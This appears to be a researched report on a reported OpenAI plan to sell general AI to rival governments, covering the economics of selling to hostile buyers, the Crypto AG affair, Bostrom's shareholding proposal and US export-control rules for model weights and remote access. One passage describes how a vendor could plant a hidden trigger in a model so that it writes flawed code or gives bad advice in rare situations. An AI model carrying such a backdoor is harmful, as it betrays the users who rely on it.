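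But the denial doesn't explain why people wanted to leave. Employees rarely think about resigning over a framework for cooperation between nations. Some of them might have misunderstood a loose conversation. Amodei is less likely to have misunderstood, because by the Journal's account he asked Brockman directly which governments he meant, and the answer included Russia and China. The reported talk with a donor also counts against the claim that these were only high-level ideas, though it is among the less well-sourced parts of the story.

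Brockman's defense is narrower than the company's. According to Marantz, Brockman says that OpenAI was never going to auction general AI to evil world powers, and that he had a more collaborative effort in mind. According to WNYC Studios, Marantz also reported the defense that the discussion was about giving the technology to these governments, not selling it. That would answer the charge of greed but not Amodei's objection, since a Russian general could use the system whether or not Russia had paid for it. It also conflicts with Clark's recollection that the aim was to get nations to pay.

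Another part of Farrow and Marantz's reporting makes the fundraising version easier to believe. From 2017 on, as Landymore summarizes it, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for general AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. Asked for his source, he said he had "heard things". One official looked into the claim and concluded that it was only a sales pitch. If this is accurate, Altman was already using fear of a rival to seek money from a government, and the countries plan would have made the same appeal to several governments at once. But the account rests largely on the word of officials whom Landymore doesn't name, and it doesn't prove that anyone planned an auction.

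OpenAI's leaders very probably discussed raising money by offering general AI to governments that were rivals of each other. It is less certain that they meant to auction it. The least convincing part of the company's denial is its claim that nobody took the idea seriously. OpenAI could do a lot to settle the matter by publishing the documents.

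## Why would selling to both rivals pay the seller, and what would it do to them?

When two buyers are enemies, each may pay not only for what a product does for it, but also to keep the product from the other or to avoid being the only one without it. Economists call the loss that one buyer suffers when its rival gets the product a negative externality. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out how much a seller could earn from this externality. It finds that a seller can collect money from buyers who receive nothing, and that it sometimes earns the most by selling to nobody. The paper is the nearest thing to a theory of what OpenAI's executives reportedly discussed in their countries plan, though no account of the plan suggests that they had read it.

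### How a seller collects from buyers who get nothing

In the model, one seller owns a single indivisible item. Each buyer puts some value on owning it and suffers some loss if another buyer gets it. The loss depends on who the other buyer is. Pakistan, for example, would mind a weapon in India's hands far more than the same weapon in Brazil's. If nobody buys, no one gains or loses anything.

The seller first announces rules for the sale, and the buyers believe it will keep to them. Each buyer then decides whether to take part, without knowing what the others will do, and those that take part follow the rules. The seller can't take money from a buyer that refuses, or make it take the item.

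A buyer that refuses the seller's offer is still affected by what the seller does with the other buyers, whereas a bidder who skips an ordinary auction loses nothing. The seller therefore earns the most by telling each buyer that if it refuses, the item will go to the rival it fears most. A buyer that believes this will pay up to the full amount it would lose if that rival got the item.

If everyone knows everyone's values, the most the seller can collect is

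R = ΣFᵢ + max(0, maxᵢ(vᵢ − Hᵢ))

Fᵢ is the worst loss buyer i could suffer if another buyer got the item, vᵢ is what the item is worth to buyer i, and Hᵢ is the total harm to the others if buyer i owned it. The seller can collect the sum of every buyer's Fᵢ, plus whatever it gains by selling the item. Harm to the others reduces the gain from a sale because the seller can charge buyers only for losses they avoid. If Hᵢ exceeds vᵢ for every buyer, a sale would add nothing, and the seller does best to keep the item and charge the buyers for not selling it.

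The paper's title refers to Ukraine, which inherited a large nuclear arsenal from the Soviet Union, including 176 intercontinental missiles. Maintaining it would have cost over $5 billion a year by one estimate. The United States and Russia had no use for the old weapons but worried about who else might get them. Several countries, especially in the Middle East, were interested. Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up, and in 1994 it got $350 million in American economic aid, $350 million for dismantling and another $200 million from President Clinton. Russia is assumed to have canceled about $900 million of Ukraine's debts.

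Jehiel and colleagues claim only that their no-sale result resembles this story. They offer no evidence that Ukraine threatened to sell a warhead to anyone, and part of the money covered the cost of dismantling missiles. Their other example fits an AI vendor better. By late 1994, China had agreed not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries. In return, the United States agreed to lift a year-old embargo on satellite exports to China, so China gained access to American technology by agreeing not to sell.

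### An illustration with two hostile states

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, are each considering buying general AI from the same vendor. The numbers below are invented and show each state's gain or loss compared with neither having the AI, before subtracting the price it pays.

| | B has the AI | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A has the AI** | A −5, B −5 | A +10, B −30 |
| **A does not** | A −30, B +10 | A 0, B 0 |

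A rival gains 10 if it alone has the AI and loses 30 if only the other has it. If both have it, their advantages cancel out and each faces a somewhat more dangerous enemy.

Suppose first that a vendor sets one price and sells to anyone who pays it. If B doesn't buy, buying raises A's payoff from 0 to 10, so A will pay up to 10. If B does buy, buying raises A's payoff from −30 to −5, so A will pay up to 25.

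A and B face a prisoner's dilemma in the strict sense. At any price below 10, each buys whether or not the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had bought. At a price of 8, for instance, each ends at −13 instead of 0.

At prices between 10 and 25, the result depends on what each state expects the other to do. If each expects the other not to buy, neither buys and the vendor earns nothing. If each expects the other to buy, both do. Both outcomes are stable because neither state gains by changing its decision alone. At a price of 24, the vendor earns 48 if both buy, and each state ends at −29. A vendor charging a price in this range would therefore benefit from rumors in each state that its rival is about to buy. At prices above 25, neither state buys.

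If the vendor threatens to supply only the rival, and the states believe it, a state that refuses to deal ends up at −30. It will therefore accept any deal that leaves it even slightly better off than that.

| Deal | A before paying | A pays | B before paying | B pays | Vendor collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive sale to A | +10 | 40 | −30 | 0 | 40 |
| Sale to both | −5 | 25 | −5 | 25 | 50 |
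| Sale to neither | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

Each state pays the difference between its position under the deal and −30. The formula also gives 60, because it adds two fears of 30 and nothing for a sale, since a value of 10 minus a harm of 30 is negative. Jehiel and colleagues' model allows only one item and one winner, so the figure of 50 for selling to both comes from extending it.

After paying, both states end at −30 under all three deals. The vendor does best when it sells to neither because the rivalry then does no damage. An exclusive sale does 20 of damage to the two states combined and a sale to both does 10, which reduces what the vendor can collect.

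To be sure of the 60, the vendor needs one more rule: a state that accepts while the other refuses gets the AI to itself for just under 10. Accepting is then slightly better for each state, whatever the other does. Both accept, pay almost 30 each and gain nothing, though they could have kept their money if both had refused. This resembles the countries plan as Jack Clark remembered it, in which not funding OpenAI would be dangerous.

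An exclusive sale is the easiest of the three deals to arrange, because an ordinary auction will do, but it earns the seller the least. *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2011) studies auctions in which the highest bidder pays its bid and the bidders care who wins. Each bidder will pay up to the difference between its payoff from winning, before paying, and its payoff if its rival wins, which here is 10 − (−30), or 40. If A bids 15, B would rather win at 16 and end at −6 than lose and end at −30, so the bids climb to 40 for something worth 10.

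If a law bars the vendor from selling to B, A no longer has to fear that B will get the AI, so A will pay at most 10 for the product and nothing for protection. B still fears a sale to A and will pay 30 to prevent it, which is now the most the vendor can collect. A ban that covers only sales therefore leaves the vendor with a reason to take B's money and deny the AI to A. If the law also bars that payment, the vendor's best option is to sell to A for 10. In either case, A ends at 0, compared with −30 before the ban, and B stays at −30.

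### Would the states believe the vendor?

All the larger sums depend on the seller being able to commit to its rules, including a rule not to sell. Jehiel and colleagues state this assumption and warn that the analysis becomes more complicated without it.

An American company can credibly threaten Beijing that it will supply only Washington, because it would probably do that anyway. Threatening Washington that it will supply only Beijing is much riskier, because the US government licenses the company's exports and buys its products. In the illustration, supplying one state alone brings in about 10, and few companies would risk their position at home for that. The company can therefore frighten the foreign rival more easily than its own government, which makes the symmetrical 60 unlikely.

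Exclusivity is harder to promise. Suppose A pays 40 to be the only owner. B is now at −30 and would pay up to 25 for its own copy, so the vendor can sell again and collect 65 in total. A ends at −45, worse than if it had refused to deal at all. A can foresee this, so it won't pay 40 without a guarantee. Customers of ordinary suppliers also worry that the supplier will later make a deal with a competitor at their expense, but they can usually enforce an exclusive contract in court. Probably no court would enforce an American company's promise to the Russian army never to supply the Pentagon.

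A promise to sell to neither is even harder to make credible. Ukraine could dismantle its missiles, but a company that deletes its model weights can't prove that it has no other copy, and its engineers still know how to train the model again. The vendor could collect 30 from each state and then repeat the scheme the next year.

Selling to both requires neither of these promises, because once both states have the AI, the vendor has no exclusivity left to break. A vendor that can't bind itself will therefore tend to sell to both, even though the rivalry then destroys 10 that selling to neither would have preserved and that the vendor could have collected if the states had trusted its promise. This result comes from the illustration, but it agrees with Jehiel and colleagues' general expectation that outcomes move further from the social optimum when sellers can't commit.

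A vendor that sells remote access can later demand more money from either customer by threatening to end its access. A sensible buyer would therefore pay less up front for remote access than for a copy of the weights.

The two states could also agree not to buy. Such an arms control agreement would leave each with a payoff of 0 and the seller with nothing. But if A trusts B to stay out, A can acquire the AI alone on favorable terms. Jehiel and colleagues show that such boycotts fail when the buyers can't pay each other. If they can, then for almost any selling scheme the buyers can find an agreement that leaves them better off, and for any agreement the seller anticipates, it can find a scheme that tempts some of them to break it. Jehiel and colleagues thought an understanding between the United States and Russia was likely in Ukraine's case, but found it harder to imagine Washington paying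 possible buyers in the Middle East to stay away.

Real vendors also don't know what each state privately thinks the AI is worth, or how much harm each could do with it. Jehiel and colleagues consider a case with two buyers, where each buyer's value for the item and the harm it would do to the other are random numbers between 0 and 1 that only that buyer knows. The seller earns the most by refusing to sell to anyone who values the item below ¾, compared with ½ if buyers did no harm to each other. It still charges every buyer at least ⅜, including those with no chance of getting the item. On average the seller earns about 1.11, although no buyer values the item at more than 1, and most of that comes from each buyer's fear that the other will get it.

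However, when buyers have hidden information, the seller can't tell from their bids which one would do the most damage, because each bids according to its own gain. The seller may then sell to a dangerous buyer even though everyone together would be better off if it kept the item. With an AI system, the state willing to pay the most might well be the one with the most aggressive plans for it.

### What if the rival can build its own?

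The vendor's threat depends on its monopoly. If each state in the illustration could build an equivalent AI at a cost of 12, a state left behind would do so and end at −17 (−5 for parity and −12 for the cost) instead of −30. The most the vendor could collect for selling to both would fall from 50 to 24, since neither state would pay more than 12 for something it could build for 12. The most it could collect for selling to neither would fall from 60 to 34. Exclusive access would be worth little because it would last only until the rival finished building its own AI.

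A state may suffer a good deal while it builds its own system. But leading Chinese models trail the American frontier by well under a year, so at that pace China would be behind for some months if a vendor supplied only Washington. Most other states could not catch up at all. The threat to supply only a rival is therefore weaker against the great powers most able to build their own systems, and these were among the reported customers in the countries plan. A vendor would have more power over pairs of smaller rivals, though they also have less money. A second vendor would weaken the threat further, because a state refused by one company could turn to the other.

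### Would a military trust a foreign supplier?

A state that buys its rival's technology, or technology that its rival also uses, has to wonder whose interests the product serves. The best-known warning is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* reports that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in equal shares in June 1970, and that the CIA became its sole owner in June 1994. The new owners rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages.

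IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted when the story became public in 2020 that those customers included both India and Pakistan, as well as Iran. So one company supplied sensitive security equipment to both sides of a great rivalry, and a foreign intelligence service could listen to both. Buenos Aires Times' *CIA was able to read Argentina's encrypted messages during Malvinas War* reports that more than 120 countries were exposed and that the company earned the two agencies millions of dollars. During the 1982 war over the Falkland Islands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas, Washington shared information from Argentina's messages with Britain. National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) reports that the dictatorships behind Operation Condor, a joint campaign of repression in South America, also used the machines without knowing who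 owned the company.

Switzerland's neutrality did not protect Crypto AG's customers. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) explains that, according to a parliamentary inquiry, the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known about the company's secret ownership since 1993 and used that knowledge to decrypt foreign communications without telling the responsible minister. SecurityWeek quotes parliament's statement that the government bears some responsibility because the company exported "vulnerable" machines for years. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland also gained from the eavesdropping, notably during a hostage affair in Libya.

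Crypto AG's customers kept the cipher machines in their own buildings, but this didn't protect them because the weakness was built into the machines. An army with its own copy of a model's weights would face a similar problem, even if it ran the model on an isolated network. The vendor could have trained the model to write flawed code or give bad advice in rare situations, and the army can't find such a defect by inspecting the billions of numbers that make up the weights. It could also test the model at length and still miss the input that triggers the defect.

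On the other hand, the CIA and BND could read the communications of more than 120 countries, and many governments kept buying for decades. Some may have had no better choice, and the spying was secret. Today's buyers know about it, and an openly American vendor can't present itself as neutral. Distrust would probably lower what a rival's military pays and limit what it uses the AI for, but not end its interest.

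The Crypto AG problem, a buyer's fear that the model is rigged, also hurts a sale to both rivals more than it hurts a payment to withhold the model from a rival. A state that expects a rigged model will pay little to own it, but it may still pay a lot to keep a sound one away from an enemy that the vendor favors.

### Does parity keep the peace?

The reported defense of the countries plan was that no great power would dare to attack if all of them had the same AI. In the illustration, parity is better than a one-sided lead because the two states lose a total of 10 instead of 20. But this result is assumed, and it depends on whether −5 is a fair estimate of how each state would fare under parity.

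In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that general AI could make economies grow so fast that a large gap in development would become a gap in military power. He worries that rivals who are shut out might compete regardless of the consequences or turn to sabotage. On this view, a big lead is dangerous, and a sale that closed it would ease tensions.

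But Bostrom also describes a danger in small leads. The leading developer may need to pause to test safeguards before making its system more capable. If competitors are close behind, pausing means losing to someone less careful. He presents this as one of two views of general AI. On the other view, general AI is just another general-purpose technology and competition is healthy. He doesn't choose between them in the paper.

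The two dangers are compatible because one concerns the states that use AI and the other the organizations that develop it. A single vendor could in theory supply two rivals equally while staying far enough ahead of other developers to pause if needed, but both customers would have to give up their own projects. Bostrom thinks that a rival such as China would probably build its own AI anyway, for fear that Washington would restrict what American companies may sell. If the vendor hands over weights, it also gives the rival's engineers a leading model to study, which would help create a close race that makes it harder for developers to be cautious.

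The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak, too. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can still destroy the other after suffering an attack. Bostrom's list of military uses for general AI includes planning, logistics, drones, weapons research and cyber operations, and most of these help an attacker at least as much as a defender. Two armies with the same model also aren't necessarily equally strong. A state with ten times as many computers can run ten times as many copies, and one with better weapons can do more with the model's advice.

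Even if the two rivals had real parity, the next model could end it. Getting that model a few months late might be enough to frighten one side, so the seller could sell upgrades every year to two states that each fear falling behind. No pair of rivals has yet tried this, so the evidence for and against it is mostly analogy. Selling to both might still be safer than leaving one far behind, if those were the only choices. But it looks like a poor way to prevent an arms race, because it gives both states a reason to keep paying and probably to keep building as well.

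### Selling shares instead

Bostrom's own proposal, open global investment, would also let rival governments put money into a general AI company, but as shareholders. In its fullest version, one publicly traded American corporation develops general AI, and private investors and governments around the world buy its shares. He would encourage strategic rivals to buy too, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any single country. Shares with more votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. He also describes a version with several competing companies, which is closer to the present situation.

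Bostrom wants governments to pay to get a share of the profits and some say in how the company develops and sells its products, rather than out of fear, as in the countries plan. A government that stays out gives up a return on its money, but nobody threatens to arm its enemy. Wealthy and powerful people in each country would also hold shares, giving them a personal reason to oppose seizing the company.

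To address the problem of broken promises, he suggests making it harder for Washington to seize the company through treaties, data centers in several countries and a technical veto. A group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centers would run only while enough of those countries kept sending a signed message. No single government could stop the company, but a large enough group could if their rights were violated. Of the arrangements considered here, only this one would let foreign states enforce a promise without an American court, though it is hard to imagine Washington accepting a foreign off switch on its most important computers.

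The host government's control over sales is a more basic difficulty. The company would remain subject to American law, and Bostrom expects that Washington might restrict foreign sales of the most capable AI. In the illustration, suppose B owns 20% of a vendor that may sell only to A and does so for 10. Ignoring the vendor's costs, B's share of the revenue is 2, but it is 30 worse off because A has the AI. Profits as large as Bostrom thinks possible could change that result, but only for a state that trusts Washington to let it collect them. Investors from countries under American sanctions might need special waivers even to buy the shares.

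Bostrom concedes that shares are "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own AI programs, but he argues that they might make those programs less urgent or smaller. He adds that rivals would have stronger reasons to race against a nationalized American project or a privately held company. The comparison seems fair, since a government with a stake in the company has a little more to lose if it fails. The industry has moved slightly in this direction since he wrote, with Anthropic preparing to list its shares. But Anthropic also bans Chinese-controlled customers, so being allowed to invest in a company does not guarantee being allowed to buy its product.

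## Is it legal for a US company to sell an AI system to a rival's military?

No American law bans such a sale outright. Whether the company needs a license, and from which department, depends on what it hands over, who receives it and how much help it provides. As of early December 2026, a company would almost certainly break the law by tuning a model to fly attack drones for the Chinese army without first getting a license. It could perhaps send the untuned weights to some Chinese army institutes without one, because the rule on military customers in China covers only listed items, and no entry on the list names model weights.

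The exporter has to go through every step of the test, because a license requirement at any step is enough to stop the sale.

### What kind of item is it?

Commerce's rules don't cover anything the State Department controls as a weapon, so the vendor first checks the Munitions List. A general-purpose model is probably not on it, but the vendor's changes to the model can bring it closer to being covered. The Commerce Control List also includes the "600 series", which covers less sensitive military equipment, such as army trucks, and software specially designed for that equipment. Exporting this software to China generally requires a license, and Commerce reviews the application in line with the arms embargo.

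An unmodified American model falls under the EAR, so the vendor next looks for its ECCN. Commerce removed 4E091, the unenforced entry for the weights of the most advanced closed models, on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Without that entry, the natural class for a general-purpose model is EAR99, the catch-all for items that are subject to the EAR but fit no entry, which usually includes ordinary office software. A vendor can generally send EAR99 items to China without a license unless the customer or the intended use triggers a license requirement. Exports to Russia are more restricted because broad sanctions also cover many ordinary goods.

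How the vendor delivers the model may change its export classification. A file of weights doesn't encrypt anything, but an installed system includes software to run the model, and that software normally encrypts its network connections. Encryption has its own entries on the control list. Even mass-market encryption software needs a license if it is going to a military user in China, according to *Commerce Creates Military End User List Restricting US Exports*. An installed system could therefore need a license even if the weights alone would not.

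Commerce could also argue that the weights are controlled "technology", which the 2018 export control statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic apparently treated a model this way. In a note on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown points out that the letter doesn't identify the other item. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, and it wasn't written with AI in mind. A model that reliably explained how to build a listed machine would fit the definition better than one that drafts memos.

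Commerce could control future models without winning this argument. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Vendors would then know which models need a license, and any company's earlier classification would be out of date.

### Is the customer on a list?

If the model is EAR99, the Country Chart requires no license for China, and the outcome depends on the customer and the use.

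BIS keeps two relevant lists of organizations. The Entity List covers those it considers a danger to national security or foreign policy, and each entry specifies which items need a license. Many Chinese military research institutes are listed with a license requirement for everything subject to the EAR, including an EAR99 model. The Military End-User List covers organizations that BIS and other departments have found to be military end users. It is less useful against an AI sale, because listing a Chinese organization there requires a license only for items that the military end-use rule already covers.

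A listed institute can have subsidiaries that are on neither list. In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule extending the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more by listed organizations, but suspended it two months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. If a listed institute owns 60% of a software company in Shanghai, for now the institute's listing doesn't extend to the company, but the vendor still has to ask whether the institute is the real customer.

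When the rule takes effect, it will combine the stakes of listed owners, so it will apply to a company with two such owners holding 30% and 20%. Control through board seats alone will not count, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The new date matches an extension of the trade truce between the United States and China, so another postponement is quite possible.

### The gap in the military end-use rule

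An army institute is a military end user even if it is not on the Entity List. The military end-use rule covers every item for Russia, but for China it covers only the items listed by ECCN in a supplement to the regulations. An EAR99 model has no ECCN, so the rule does not automatically apply when the vendor sends it to a Chinese military user.

This reading follows from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. The BIS website marks the December 2024 text as current, and the section was still in place under the same title in July 2026. BIS proposed wider controls in July 2024 in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), but the December text still has the narrower list for China. An exporter should check the supplement again before relying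 on any of this, because BIS broadened the list in April 2020 to deny more exports to military users in China, Russia and Venezuela (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020).

BIS can close the gap for a particular sale at any time, because its notices under the same section can cover "any item", listed or not. So the vendor can send unlisted software only as long as BIS doesn't know about the sale or doesn't object to it.

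Other end-use rules aren't limited to a list of items. BIS requires a license for any item that the exporter knows will be used in certain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons work, or in certain rockets and drones. If the institute designs cruise missiles, the exporter needs a license to send it an EAR99 model for that work, even though the military end-use rule doesn't cover the model.

The rule applies to customers outside their home countries only if BIS has listed them by name, so a Chinese military company's unlisted office in Singapore is not covered by this rule. Inside China the lists are not exhaustive, so the vendor has to find out for itself whether an unlisted customer is a military end user.

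In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a company that notices strong signs of military use and sells a listed item anyway may be liable, even if it never asks how the buyer will use the item.

### Intelligence services and American helpers

The rule on military-intelligence users closes the gap for one part of the armed forces, because it covers even an EAR99 model. The vendor needs a license if it knows that the sale is for a military-intelligence user or use. BIS can also send a notice under this rule, and it relied partly on this power for its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

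Separate rules limit what Americans can do, regardless of the item involved. They apply to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, along with American companies and anyone inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally used this power against weapons of mass destruction. The 2018 statute also required the President to control American support for foreign military intelligence services, and BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added that requirement to the regulations.

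These limits matter for AI because they cover services. Suppose an American engineer flies to Beijing to help a military-intelligence bureau search intercepted messages with a Chinese open-weight model. The engineer needs a license even though no American item has left the country. If the engineer helps an ordinary army supply unit instead, these limits probably don't apply, though the arms rules might.

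### Help with weapons

The State Department's definition of a defense service covers help with the design, engineering, maintenance, operation and use of defense articles. It also covers military training of foreign forces, including training given as advice. Defense articles can be foreign-made. A Chinese fighter aircraft matches the description on the Munitions List just as an American one does, so an engineer who helps the Chinese air force maintain it is providing a defense service.

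This is the strictest part of the test for an AI vendor. Even if the model is EAR99, the vendor may need the State Department's approval to connect it to a warship's radar or teach naval officers to plan an attack with it. The information its engineers bring may also be controlled technical data.

The embargo section of the arms rules, 22 CFR 126.1, bars American companies from even proposing to sell defense articles or services to a listed country without prior approval. Anyone who learns of such a proposal must inform the State Department. A company could therefore break the law just by inviting China or Russia to bid for a weapons system. The ban on proposals doesn't apply to an ordinary general-purpose model, since that is not a defense article.

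### License review and penalties

A company that needs a license for one of these sales should expect a refusal, because there is a presumption of denial for Chinese military users and a stricter policy for Russian ones. The military end-use rule applies the same standards to items that need a license for some other reason. For example, if a vendor's encryption software already needs a license for China and the customer is the Chinese navy, the presumption of denial applies. The only license exception left under that rule covers certain exports for the US government's own purposes, which wouldn't help a vendor.

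Violating the EAR can lead to prison, fines and loss of export privileges, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes in connection with Chinese chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum penalty for a willful violation at twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine. For a company with billions in revenue, losing the right to export would probably be much worse than the fine, because the company would also lose its lawful foreign business. The Commerce Department is solely responsible for investigating violations, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. The arms export law has separate penalties.

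### Does remote access count as an export?

Most of the rules so far apply only if an item leaves the country or reaches a foreign person. With remote access, the weights stay on the vendor's server. For years, BIS told cloud companies in three advisory opinions (written answers to companies' questions) that such a service is not in itself an export.

The first, from January 2009, responded to a company's question about renting computing power over the internet. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that the service is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider is not the exporter if the customer then exports the results, and it doesn't have to ask about a customer's nationality.

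Under the conditions BIS attached, a provider makes an export if it sends controlled software to the customer in order to connect. Manuals and consulting can count as exports of technology. The limits on American services still apply, so a provider that knows it is directly assisting a missile program in certain countries needs a license. BIS added that the Treasury Department might require a separate license for some customers under sanctions.

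In the second opinion, of January 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud provider doesn't need deemed-export licenses merely because its foreign administrators can see customers' controlled data. Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* explains that the exemption covers only what customers have put on the servers. It would not cover an AI vendor's foreign engineer who opens the vendor's own weights, if those weights were controlled.

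The third is the closest to an AI service. A company had asked about an online store where customers use programs on the seller's server without downloading them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that this involves no export of software. The answer covered certain restricted encryption programs on American servers. BIS saw no basis for requiring a license, even when the users worked for foreign governments. On this reasoning, a foreign ministry could query a model hosted in California without the vendor exporting the model.

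But BIS said that such a case might involve an export of technology. The customers in 2014 got back their own data after processing, while a language model can also return information the customer never had. If it produced instructions for making a controlled engine part, the answer might be an export, unless the information was already public. Nobody has settled how a vendor should check millions of answers for this.

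The opinions also depend on their facts, as BIS warned in 2009 and the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) repeated. The provider in the 2009 opinion couldn't see which programs its customers were running, but an AI vendor supplies the program and can usually read the requests. The vendor may therefore know much more about a military use, and the service limits depend on what the provider knows.

Commerce departed from its older position in its June 2026 letter, where it treated API access to Anthropic's models as a controlled release. Mayer Brown notes that the three opinions were still on the BIS website afterwards. One of Anthropic's customers has sued, claiming among other things that Commerce exceeded its powers. Congress had been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, and BIS had supported it. That support suggests BIS was not sure it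 already had the authority, though an agency might also want Congress to remove a doubt.

The bill had not become law when BIS issued its November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to the 2009 guidance and questions whether BIS has the authority for all of it. The rule applies to chips in overseas data centers and does not establish that every answer from an AI model is an export, so the older position still looks like the better reading of the general rules. But a vendor that relied on that position to serve a sensitive customer would be taking a risk.

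### Four offers

The table applies these rules to four offers by the California vendor. Nearly every ban in this field prohibits acting without a license, so "forbidden in practice" means the government would refuse the license or start from a presumption of refusal.

| Offer | Forbidden in practice | Needs a license | Probably allowed | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to a Chinese military institute | Delivery to military intelligence; delivery with listed software | Delivery to an institute on the Entity List whose entry covers the item | Sending a bare EAR99 file to an institute that no other rule covers | Whether the weights are really EAR99 |
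| Remote access for a civilian Chinese firm with defense customers | Knowing support for military intelligence | Controlled software or technical help sent along with the service | Ordinary access from a US server | Whether access is an export; whether some answers are |
| A model adapted to a weapon for the same institute | The adaptation, and even a proposal to do it | State's approval for any defense service | Very little | Where general technical help becomes help with a weapon |
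| Weights published for all | Publishing a model that is itself a munition without approval | Later help with weapons or for military intelligence | Publication, and downloads by any army | Whether Commerce can stop a release beforehand |

Suppose a vendor sends only a file of general-purpose weights to a Chinese naval institute that studies ship maintenance. BIS has not listed the institute, and it does no intelligence work. If the file is EAR99, the published rules appear to require no license, even though the vendor knows that the navy will use it.

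Small changes in the facts reverse this result. The vendor needs a license if the institute is on the Entity List with an entry covering all items, or if the vendor knew the institute would share the model with naval intelligence and it does. Installing the model with encryption software may also require a license. If the vendor's engineers show the institute how to repair a warship with the model's help, they are probably providing a defense service. The rules do leave a gap, but it covers a model file supplied with almost no help, and most military customers want more than that.

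A vendor that relied on this gap would risk BIS finding it too. BIS could then require a license for the next delivery by issuing a single notice. To sell to a similar institute in Russia, the vendor would need a license from the start.

**Remote access for a civilian firm.** Now suppose a software company in Shenzhen that mostly serves shops, but also has contracts with the navy, wants an account on the vendor's service. Under the 2009 and 2014 opinions, the vendor isn't exporting anything when the firm sends requests to a server in California, so the military end-use rule doesn't apply.

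Even if a court accepted Commerce's newer view that access is an export, the vendor might not need a license. For a license to be required, the model would have to be on the list for Chinese military users, or BIS would have to send a notice. The firm buying access would also have to be a military end user, or the vendor would have to know that the access was for a military end use. The definition of a military end user covers companies whose work is meant to support military end uses, but it sets no share of revenue at which a mostly civilian company qualifies. A contract to maintain the navy's missiles would very likely be enough, but one for naval payroll software probably wouldn't.

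If the vendor can see from the account's requests that the firm is analyzing intercepted communications for military intelligence, continuing the service could violate the limits on American support, even if access is not an export. The vendor would also need to check the firm against the Treasury's sanctions lists.

The server's location has mattered since November 2026. If a vendor runs the model in a data center in Malaysia, the data center's chips may fall under a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In the rule's preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS says the rule also covers computing for a non-Chinese customer that is in turn "providing SI models to a D:5 company" ("SI" is the government's new term for AI). The rule requires a license above a threshold of computing power. BIS reviews applications case by case, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced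 Semiconductors* (2026), so a license is at least possible.

**A model adapted to a military task.** The naval institute asks the vendor to train the model to coordinate armed drones in an attack on ships. This is the clearest of the four cases. The vendor's engineers would be helping a foreign military develop a weapon, which is a defense service, and the tuned model could well be a controlled item itself. The vendor needs State Department approval even to propose the work, and the department's policy is to deny such approvals for China.

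Keeping the tuned model on an American server would not help. The engineers provide the service by assisting the institute, wherever the weights are stored, and BIS's cloud opinions do not cover the State Department's rules.

Other military tasks are less clear. If the institute wants the model to translate general news or plan cafeteria deliveries, the vendor isn't obviously helping with any defense article. Translating repair manuals for the same drones is closer to a defense service, because the definition includes maintenance. If the vendor trained the model to be better in general and the institute later applied that improvement to weapons, the answer would depend on what the vendor knew and what it had agreed to do. A careful company would ask the State Department for a ruling before starting work.

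**Weights published for everyone.** The vendor needs no license to post an ordinary model's weights without restrictions, even if it expects the naval institute and its Russian counterpart to download them. The export controls exclude published material.

Before the model is published, a private delivery to the institute has to go through the whole test, but afterwards the vendor could email the institute the identical file without a license. If the vendor trains a private version for the institute and doesn't publish it, the test applies again to the new weights. Help with a published model also remains controlled, so an American engineer can't adapt it to a Chinese missile on the grounds that anyone could have downloaded the original.

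The arms rules restrict publication more tightly. The State Department has long held that releasing technical data on weapons requires authorization, and that merely posting the data does not make it public. A company could therefore publish a general-purpose model, but it would need approval to publish one it had tuned to guide a missile.

It is unclear whether Commerce could block an ordinary release in advance. A model is subject to the EAR until it is published, so BIS could send the developer a letter requiring a license for any transfer to foreigners. The developer would answer that a published model is no longer subject to the EAR, and that the regulation requires only that the model be publicly available, not that the government approve its release. The June 2026 letter didn't settle the question because it concerned closed models, whose weights Anthropic had no plan to publish.

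## How has the United States controlled model weights and rented computing power?

For 22 months, the Commerce Control List had an entry specifically for the weights of powerful AI models. The Biden administration added it a week before leaving office, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced the entry and repealed it on November 19, 2026. The repealing rule also restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies by data centers outside the United States.

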